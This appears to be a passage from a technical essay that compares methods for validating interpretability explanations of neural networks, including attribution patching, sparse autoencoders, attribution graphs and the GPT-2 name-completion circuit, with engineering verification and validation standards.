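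Refinement can also converge to a different quantity from the one a researcher wants. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, distinguish two ways of using integrated gradients. The first moves one attention head along the path while everything else stays fixed, and with enough steps it gives that head's exact patching effect. The second, the edge version, moves all the components together, so its scores mix each component's own effect with effects that depend on the others. Adding steps does not remove that mixture. The edge version is popular because it needs little compute. With ten steps, it takes ten backward passes per prompt, whereas treating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads separately would take 10,240 passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task.

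### How large the gaps are

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects and found an R² of 0.27, which means that the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. The estimates were also about twice as large as the exact effects on average. When they traced the worst case step by step, the effect levelled off, as in the invented example. The paper's title is still accurate, because rough estimates can rank connections well enough to find a circuit.

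Zhang and Wang measured the gap for 14 combinations of network and task. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest exact effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Attribution patching's errors ran from 7 to 69 percent. They also tested a correction that adds the curvature of the score, which a second backward pass can compute, and this correction can also run in several steps. Four of the combinations are shown below, with the two refined methods using equal compute per head. In the "names" task the network completes a sentence with the right person's name, and in the "facts" task it completes a factual statement.

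| Network and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Curvature correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | too expensive | 3.5% |

Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left it out. The curvature correction moved it to 12th.

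In the Pythia row, integrated gradients had an error of 17.26 percent with 10 steps and 18.47 percent with 35, which would be a warning sign in a grid study. In theory, the single-head version's only approximation is its finite number of steps, so its error should approach zero as steps are added. The curvature correction's error should fall at least as fast as one over the square of the number of steps, but it also improved little after about ten. Zhang and Wang attribute this to unusually large changes in activity on this task. Such changes could make convergence slow or erratic, but they would not leave a permanent floor near 18 percent. A floor would suggest that the estimate and the exact patch measure slightly different things, that rounding has become important, or that the code has a bug, and an engineer would look for the cause before using either number.

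Accuracy on one network is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching, layer by layer, in two networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

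Researchers can estimate the error without patching every component. Zhang and Wang compute a reliability score for each component by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. In one test on Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89 percent of those with a relative error above 0.5. But this flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of those flagged had errors that large. The score is useful for choosing which components to recheck, but too crude to serve as an error bar.

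Another option is to measure a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that the errors on a single prompt are often in the same direction. They used some of the 256 exact measurements allowed per layer on a representative sample, then shifted every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 percent less error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since calculating the shift from the components with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings.

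They also show that testing more prompts is not enough, because a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes the scatter but leaves the bias. Corrections learned on earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual statements, but raised it by 52 percent for one network on the names task. Even a perfect correction would recover only each component's individual effect, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not establish that a circuit whose parts act together is faithful.

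### What happens when the dictionary grows

The natural way to refine a sparse autoencoder is to add features to its dictionary. This improves it by at least one measure, because larger dictionaries generally reconstruct a network's activity more accurately. In 2024, Anthropic researchers writing on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread used such trends to plan three autoencoders, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, for the commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

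The features themselves change as the dictionary grows. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in a one-layer network for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary eight times larger, three features covered the same material. One responded mainly to the letters, one to the digits, and one to base64 that encoded readable text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

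Splitting alone would not trouble an engineer. Cutting every beam element in two doubles the number of elements, but the beam still has the same tip, and the tip's deflection hardly changes. If the eleven San Francisco features were pieces of the original one, researchers could add them up and compare the total with the original.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries behave this way. They trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace existing features. Others improved reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. A missing feature is fairly harmless because a larger dictionary may supply it.

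Their other experiment weakens the comparison with a grid even more. They trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary therefore adds entries for frequent combinations as well as cutting concepts into smaller pieces. This happens because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, and one Einstein feature can replace three general ones. The training objective sets no point at which this should stop. The decomposition was only rough, since the second autoencoder accounted for about 55 percent of the variation among the original features, so those three parts do not fully describe the Einstein feature.

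In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with the same dictionary size on the same network and text, changing only the random seed, and then paired the most similar features. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features appeared in both dictionaries. They saw the same effect in three language models. An older design, which penalises total feature activity, was more consistent across seeds than a newer one that fixes the number of active features.

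An engineer would compare this to two grids with equally small elements in different arrangements. Both should give the same deflection to within the numerical error, even though no element in one matches an element in the other. A low overlap between dictionaries therefore doesn't prove that they support different conclusions. Both might show that the same head copies the word "blue". The useful test is to repeat the whole analysis with a different dictionary size and starting point, and check whether the same ablations change the answer. A 30 percent overlap is a serious problem, however, for a claim that depends on one particular feature, such as a feature for deception.

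### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* build circuits out of features on a larger scale. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which describes the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Its features take the network's activity at one layer as input and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*, whose components are features that a person can try to label.

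The best replacement model for an 18-layer research network predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. An explanation built from the replacement model alone would therefore often explain a token that the original did not predict.

For each prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at the values the original network produced. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an *error node*. The output then matches the original exactly. The graph shows how much each word, feature and error node contributed to the answer, directly or through other features. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it doesn't explain why the network attended to one word rather than another.

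Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in. A researcher can see that an error node contributed to the answer, but not what caused it or what it represents. *Circuit Tracing* therefore scores each graph by the share of influence from prompt to answer that passes through features rather than error nodes. The rest of the influence is unexplained. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

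An error node resembles the residual that an equation solver reports. The solver computes a residual by putting its current answer into the equations and measuring how far they are from balancing. Roy warns that engineers cannot infer the size of the error in the quantity of interest from a small residual alone. He suggests determining it from a few runs. In a simulation of fluid moving through a bed of packed spheres, engineers ran the solver until the residuals were ten million times smaller than at the start, and treated that result as exact. They then compared the earlier steps with it and found that a millionfold reduction was enough to bring the pressure gradient within 0.01 percent of its final value.

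The same caution applies to error nodes. An error node may carry the detail that decides the answer even if it is small, or have no effect even if it is large. Researchers could adapt Roy's remedy by removing the error nodes on a sample of prompts, recording how much the answers change, and checking whether the graph's score predicts the change.

However, a solver reports its residual without changing the answer, whereas an attribution graph adds the error back in. An error node is therefore closer to the source term that Roache added to the Burgers equation. That term made his chosen wave fit the equation exactly, but the fit is not evidence that real fluids move like the wave. The match between an attribution graph and the network's output is also guaranteed by construction. The evidence has to come from testing the graph's predictions about interventions on the original network, which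 Anthropic's researchers do by suppressing features and watching the output.

### The case for individual neurons

Researchers developed dictionaries, transcoders and error nodes because many had concluded that single neurons were too muddled to study. Several groups questioned this conclusion in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features.

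Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader argument in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He thinks neurons that seem to do unrelated things usually started with one job and then took on related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

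Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how much weak activity to include. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for one network, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations raised the network's prediction error by 2.9 percent. The researchers also had AI agents describe each neuron, then used the descriptions to simulate when it would fire. When a neuron was strongly active, replacing it with its simulated activity repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating it. This is better evidence for the descriptions than their 95 percent accuracy at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is a fairly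 easy comparison.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the network's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on when it fires, doesn't mention the name.

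In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a network's behaviour about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the sparsity result holds in 23 open models. Allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error, the share of neurons that a network needs on each token fell as networks got larger, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent across the Gemma 3 family. The number of neurons needed still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looked less sparse once inneratom-ai included a block of neurons that is active on every token, which the original test had left alone. Under the original rule, the share kept rose from about 8 to 18 percent.

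The 286,000 neurons are far too many for a person to read as a circuit, though most of them may have nothing to do with any one behaviour. The count also isn't a failure to converge, because the largest Gemma 3 and the smallest are different networks. Comparing them is like comparing two different beams, which can't show whether the grid on either one is fine enough.

### Choosing a grid or choosing the equations

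Using more steps in integrated gradients is an example of what Roy calls solving the chosen equations correctly. The quantity being estimated is already fixed, and more steps should bring the estimate closer to it.

Choosing neurons over dictionary features is more like choosing the equations. An engineer can analyse a steel truss bar by bar because the bars are real parts, and the engineer does not choose how many there are. A solid beam has no such parts, so the engineer must decide where each element ends. Cammarata in effect claims that a network is like a truss. If he is right, researchers can stop worrying about dictionary size and random starting points, because the network fixes the list of units. But if important concepts are spread over many neurons in ways that single neurons do not reveal, even an accurate list of neurons will explain the network poorly.

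Researchers can't use refinement to choose between these views. Arora and colleagues' result doesn't settle the choice either, because if neurons and dictionary features give equally sparse circuits, researchers need other grounds for preferring one. Validation could help by testing descriptions of the neurons and of the dictionary features in the same network. Researchers could use each set of descriptions to predict the effects of new interventions and compare how accurate the predictions are.

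Researchers can plot reconstruction error against dictionary size, as engineers plot error against grid spacing, but changing the dictionary's size also changes which concepts the explanation contains. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task. That is reasonable for a practical purpose, such as finding a component to monitor, when the researcher can test the monitor directly. A dictionary chosen this way is weaker support for a claim that the network represents Einstein as a single concept, because a dictionary of another size might have only separate entries for "scientist" and "Germany".

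The number of neurons a circuit keeps is one setting that does behave like a grid. A circuit that keeps them all reproduces the MLP layers exactly and needs no error node. A researcher could keep 4, 8 and 16 percent of the neurons and check whether the error shrinks steadily and the main pathways stay the same. Tigges and colleagues' 2.9 percent is one point on such a curve. The full set of neurons is too large to serve as an explanation, so the researcher would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation.

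## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small and the measurement of agreement

Researchers can calculate an explanation precisely and still be wrong about the network, so they also have to compare the explanation with the network. They have done this most often with a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence with the right person's name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the circuit by hand and scored it against three criteria. Other groups have since retested it with less favourable results, partly because they disagree about what counts as a fair test.

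### How the circuit chooses a name

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects.

The researchers measured the network's preference in *logits*, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3 percent of the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7 percent accuracy on the task, presumably because the right name also has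 to score higher than every other word. A circuit may therefore explain how the network chooses between the two names without explaining why it produces a name at all.

According to Wang and colleagues, the network in effect finds the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. They attribute this to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
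|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
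| Negative name movers | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the main name movers stop working |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call *path patching*. They took one head's activity from a prompt with three unrelated names and sent it only along chosen paths, such as the one straight to the output, while holding the other heads at their original values. This showed which heads affect the output directly. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and continued back towards the input.

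They also tested some of the roles. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues reversed or scrambled each signal by patching these heads from altered prompts. The logit difference came out at roughly

2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The network now chose "John" almost as firmly as it had chosen "Mary". The formula summarises the same six measurements it came from, so Schwer would call it calibrated, but it does show that position matters more than the name.

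Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that these backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which kept running in all the main tests. Ablating every MLP layer after the first makes the network unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore account for how attention moves information about the names, but not for the rest of the computation.

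### Three criteria and their scores

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of the other heads with averages over prompts that used the same template but three different names. These averages keep the sentence's grammar but lose the information about which name appears twice. In the formulas below, F is the average logit difference, M is the full network and C is the circuit. K is a set of heads from the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with those heads ablated too.

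Faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)| between the network's score and the circuit's. It was 0.46, so the circuit alone scored about 3.10, or 87 percent of the network's 3.56.

*Completeness* is a check for missing parts. If a network has two pathways that do the same job, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. Researchers can detect the omission by ablating the same set of heads, K, in the circuit C and in the full network M, because the network still has its second pathway. For a complete circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But a search that built up K one head at a time, choosing whichever made the gap largest, found gaps of up to 3.09 logits.

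*Minimality* checks for unnecessary parts. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K of other heads such that ablating v after K changes the score noticeably, as measured by |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|. For every head, they found a K that made this change at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because they could choose a different K for each head.

Judged on faithfulness alone, a simpler circuit with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers would have been the better choice. It came within 0.1 logits of the network, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Random and group ablations showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the adversarial search.

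Wang and colleagues also predicted how the intact network would behave. If it identifies the right name as the one that appears only once, a second mention of that name should cause errors. They tried prompts that introduced John and Mary, added a separate sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", and then had John give something away. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the network ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

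This evidence doesn't depend on any choice of ablation, but it is fairly weak, because the prediction gave only the direction of the change and not its size. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well, which their account does not cover.

### Comparing a simulation with a measurement

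A gap of 0.46 logits means little without an uncertainty. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually known as V&V 20, sets out how to calculate one. The engineer subtracts the measured value D from the simulated value S:

E = S − D

This comparison error has several sources:

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

Only the first term, δ_model, comes from wrong equations. The others are the numerical error, the effect of wrong input values, and the error in the measurement. The engineer doesn't know their exact values but can estimate how large each is likely to be, and if they are independent, combine them:

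u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model's own error then probably lies within E ± u_val. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range for 95 percent confidence is E ± 2u_val.

For a circuit, S can be the circuit's score and D the full network's. Suppose, in an invented example, that S is 3.1 logits and D is 3.5. The researcher estimates an uncertainty of 0.10 from using a limited number of prompts to calculate the replacement averages, 0.20 from the choice of prompts that supply them, and 0.05 from measuring the network on a sample. Then

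E = 3.1 − 3.5 = −0.4

u_val = √(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.23

The gap is larger than u_val, so the range from −0.63 to −0.17 lies below zero. By that standard, the explanation has a real shortfall. At 95 percent confidence, the range is −0.86 to +0.06, which just includes zero, so the researcher can't rule out that the gap comes from the test. Cutting the largest uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.15 would bring the 95 percent range below zero, but eliminating the measurement uncertainty would not.

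Wang and colleagues reported their gap of 0.46 without an uncertainty. The gap would count as a real shortfall at 95 percent confidence only if u_val were below 0.23. Researchers usually score the circuit and the network on the same prompts, so the sampling errors in the two scores partly cancel. In that case, they should estimate the uncertainty of the average per-prompt difference instead of treating the errors as independent.

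A real shortfall can still be too small to matter. According to Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, validation under the standard estimates the model's error, and judging whether that error meets any requirement is a separate step.

The comparison between a circuit and a simulation is flawed because the beam program calculates a deflection without using the real beam, while a circuit runs on the network's own weights. Close agreement between S and D therefore supports the list of heads, but it doesn't show that the researchers have described those heads correctly, since the scores would be the same if someone swapped the labels "induction" and "duplicate-token".

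### How the score depends on the ablation

The example assumed that the choice of replacement activity adds an uncertainty of 0.20 logits. For the real circuit, the effect may be much larger. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices a researcher makes when ablating, including which components to replace, with what, and at which positions in the text. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Then they varied the test of the name-completion circuit:

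| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit, not whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activity with that of another prompt, not an average | Lower |
| Ablate without distinguishing between positions in the text | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the averages | Higher |
| Use only prompts that begin "John and Mary", with the repeated name first | Higher |
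| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the specified positions, which best matches that description, the median score was well over 100 percent. A score over 100 percent means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full network does, perhaps because the ablation removed something that normally weakens this effect.

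The last change is to the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the network scores 4 logits on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1.5. The average scores are equal, so dividing one by the other gives a recovery of 100 percent. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75 and 300 percent, which average 187.5 percent. The circuit is wrong on both prompts, but its errors cancel when the scores are averaged first. In the real data, the percentages for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

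Only some of these differences belong in u_val. Using more prompts gives a better estimate of the same average, so that effect belongs with the numerical uncertainty. Switching from averages to zeros changes the circuit's task. The averages still indicate that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to select which name. With zeros, it also has to determine that a name comes next. Similarly, an engineer who tested a beam with its end clamped and then with its end on a spring would report two results rather than treat the difference between them as measurement error.

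Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in a network with a known circuit, the Tracr program that calculates the fraction of x's so far. One connection to its attention head carries only token positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Replacing that signal with the signal from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. An earlier study counted the connection as part of the true circuit, but its three discovery methods searched for the circuit using replacements from other inputs, so all three seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit defined by those replacements, all three were perfect.

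### Testing the circuit against chance

Even with a fixed ablation, a researcher needs something to compare the score with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned criteria similar to Wang and colleagues' into statistical tests. They applied them to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had traced by hand. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

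- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the network should be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt.
- *Independence*: with the circuit ablated, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the network's score.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

The name-completion circuit failed all three tests. A GPT-2 small circuit for the "Greater-Than" task, in which the network completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, also failed all three. The Tracr circuits behaved as expected. Two circuits from very small networks did better than the GPT-2 small circuits, and one of them passed both independence and minimality.

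A circuit that fails the equivalence test may still match the network closely, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the network and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 logits too low on every prompt would fail, while one that scores 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. Engineers would usually care more about the size of the error. A pass is also hard to interpret, because Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real difference.

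Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The name-completion circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the network, so its heads are far from an arbitrary selection. However, about 20 percent of its 963 connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

Another result casts doubt on the ablations themselves. Shi and colleagues found that replacing the circuit's activity with activity from similar prompts that had different key words did more damage than replacing the whole network's activity in the same way. This did not happen when they replaced the activity with zeros. One possible reason for the greater damage is that replacing everything gives a consistent run on the wrong prompt, while replacing only the circuit leaves the rest of the network working with signals from two different sentences.

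### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mismatch, which they call *context distortion*. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the signals that the circuit's own parts receive. An engineer who takes a bracket off an aircraft and bolts it to a test rig has a similar worry. If the rig holds the bracket more stiffly than the aircraft did, the better of two designs may perform worse in the test.

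They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of parts and calculated two scores for each circuit. The faithfulness score, F, measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the network's on 100 prompts. The behavioural score, Q, measures how often the circuit gives the same answer as the network on 100 other prompts, with the activity outside the circuit taken from randomly assigned prompts. For Greater-Than, Q is the share of answers that are later than the starting year. A pair is *misranked* when the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F.

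They first made pairs without any discovery tool, by replacing from one part to 75 percent of the parts of published circuits with others. F misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 percent of these pairs on four language tasks when its ablation also used activity from other prompts. The rate for name completion was 6.1 percent. When F's ablation used zeros instead, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4 to 53.4 percent, slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better F was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q.

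They then ran four discovery methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits each method returned. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language tasks, for three ways of ablating when calculating F. The last column gives the average difference in Q within the misranked pairs when F used other prompts.

| Discovery method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros | Loss in Q, other prompts |
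|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

So even under the mildest ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs. Changing the formula for F barely helped. Two other common scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, misranked 16.4 and 17.6 percent of the pairs across methods, compared with 18.0 percent for the main score.

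Those rates overstate the practical problem, because most of the losses are small. A loss of one point is one prompt in a hundred. With samples that small, some of the misranked pairs may be circuits of equal quality that were ordered differently by chance on the two sets of prompts. Geng and colleagues counted every misranked pair, however small the difference in Q. In the first experiment, only 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs on the language tasks differed by five points or more when F used other prompts, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 when F used zeros.

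The large effects with zeros have another explanation. Geng and colleagues also use an intervention to calculate Q, replacing everything outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. If F uses zeros, F and Q therefore test the circuit on different tasks, as Miller and colleagues' results would lead us to expect. The jump to 53.4 percent shows that the two kinds of ablation give sharply different results for Greater-Than circuits, but not which one is closer to what happens inside the intact network. A researcher who defined Q with zeros could report that the other method misranks circuits. The results with the same ablation in both scores are more informative, even though the losses are smaller.

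Geng and colleagues tested their explanation directly. They selected 100 pairs of circuits that F had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, with an average difference in Q of 3.36 points. For each pair, they restored the signals that the intact network would have sent along some of the connections outside the circuits on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 selections of connections per pair, ranging from 5 to 80 percent of the eligible groups. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made F prefer the better circuit on both the prompts used in the search and the held-out ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups was enough.

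With 50 attempts per pair, luck may have produced some of these reversals, although the check on held-out prompts limits this. At the 5 percent level, 60 of the 72 reversals found in the search survived. Geng and colleagues note that the restored signals may also have given a circuit information it should have computed itself. The experiment is good evidence that altered surroundings contribute to wrong rankings, but it does not provide a better score. Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its surroundings, and they accept that a circuit can have a high Q without being the mechanism the network uses.

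### Weight-sparse networks and causal scrubbing

Part of the difficulty is that the heads of an ordinary network depend on one another in many ways. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which they trained networks with far fewer connections. They forced most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in their sparsest networks. They trained the networks on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the network was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

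The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, which are single neurons or channels, and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. A person can check every step, which is hardly possible for a circuit of 26 whole attention heads. However, sparse networks like the one containing this circuit need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of comparable ability.

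Gao and colleagues found that their circuits performed the tasks with everything else ablated, and that the networks did badly with only the circuits ablated. They also studied a circuit that controls whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The intact network did fail on long nested lists, and the failures tracked the strength of the signal. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. This prediction is stronger than the one about "Mary" because the circuit also indicated how the error would grow.

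Even so, Gao and colleagues do not consider these circuits fully validated. The stricter standard is *causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which has two conditions. First, if two values of a node mean the same thing under the explanation, swapping one for the other should not affect performance. For instance, if a neuron's only job is to mark double quotation marks, its activity on one such mark should work just as well on another. Second, giving a node that is irrelevant under the explanation any value it has in ordinary text should not affect performance either. The first condition tests researchers' claims about what the parts do, which a faithfulness score does not test.

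The sparse circuits met the first condition on some tasks but not on others. In early experiments, the second condition was much harder to meet than ablation with averages, so Gao and colleagues settled for averages. They defend this choice against three objections from Chan and colleagues. Averages can put a network into a state that never occurs in practice, but this matters only if the circuit depends on supposedly irrelevant nodes, in which case it should usually lower the score. Averages can also have unpredictable effects, but these should make circuits look worse more often than better. Finally, averages can remove variation that the network needs. Gao and colleagues say that ablating the circuit itself makes this less likely to be a serious problem, though it does not rule it out.

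They also argue that replacing activations with averages has one advantage over patching from a matching prompt. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them leaves the name unchanged, so a circuit can score well without the part that copies it. Averages over general text remove the name, so a circuit needs that part to score well.

Their defence is reasonable for a single circuit's score, because any error probably makes the score too low. It is less convincing when researchers use scores to choose between circuits. Geng and colleagues compared the name-completion circuit with altered versions of itself. F misranked 33.9 percent of those pairs when the ablation used averages, but only 4.4 percent when it used activity from other prompts. If averages lower some circuits' scores more than others, the highest-scoring circuit may simply be the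 one they affect least. Gao and colleagues' search increases this risk because it selects nodes by their performance under the same ablation and then rescales the circuit's output to fit the task.

### What a validation report for a circuit should state

An engineer's validation report gives the conditions of the comparison along with the result. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) uses the term *validation points* for the specific input conditions that engineers test. Together, these points make up the validation domain. The table presents such a report for the name-completion circuit. Its entries come from the original study unless they name another.

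| Item | Entry for the name-completion circuit |
|---|---|
| Claim | These 26 heads choose between two names, with the MLP layers left running |
| Validation points | 15 templates, each with the two names in either order |
| Quantity | Logit difference, averaged over prompts before calculating a percentage |
| Ablation | Other heads replaced with averages from three-name prompts of the same template |
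| Comparison | S = 3.10, D = 3.56, E = −0.46 |
| Uncertainty, u_val | Missing |
| Variation between prompts | Middle half spans up to 50 percentage points (Miller and colleagues) |
| Rival circuits | A 13-head circuit comes within 0.1 logits but is less complete |
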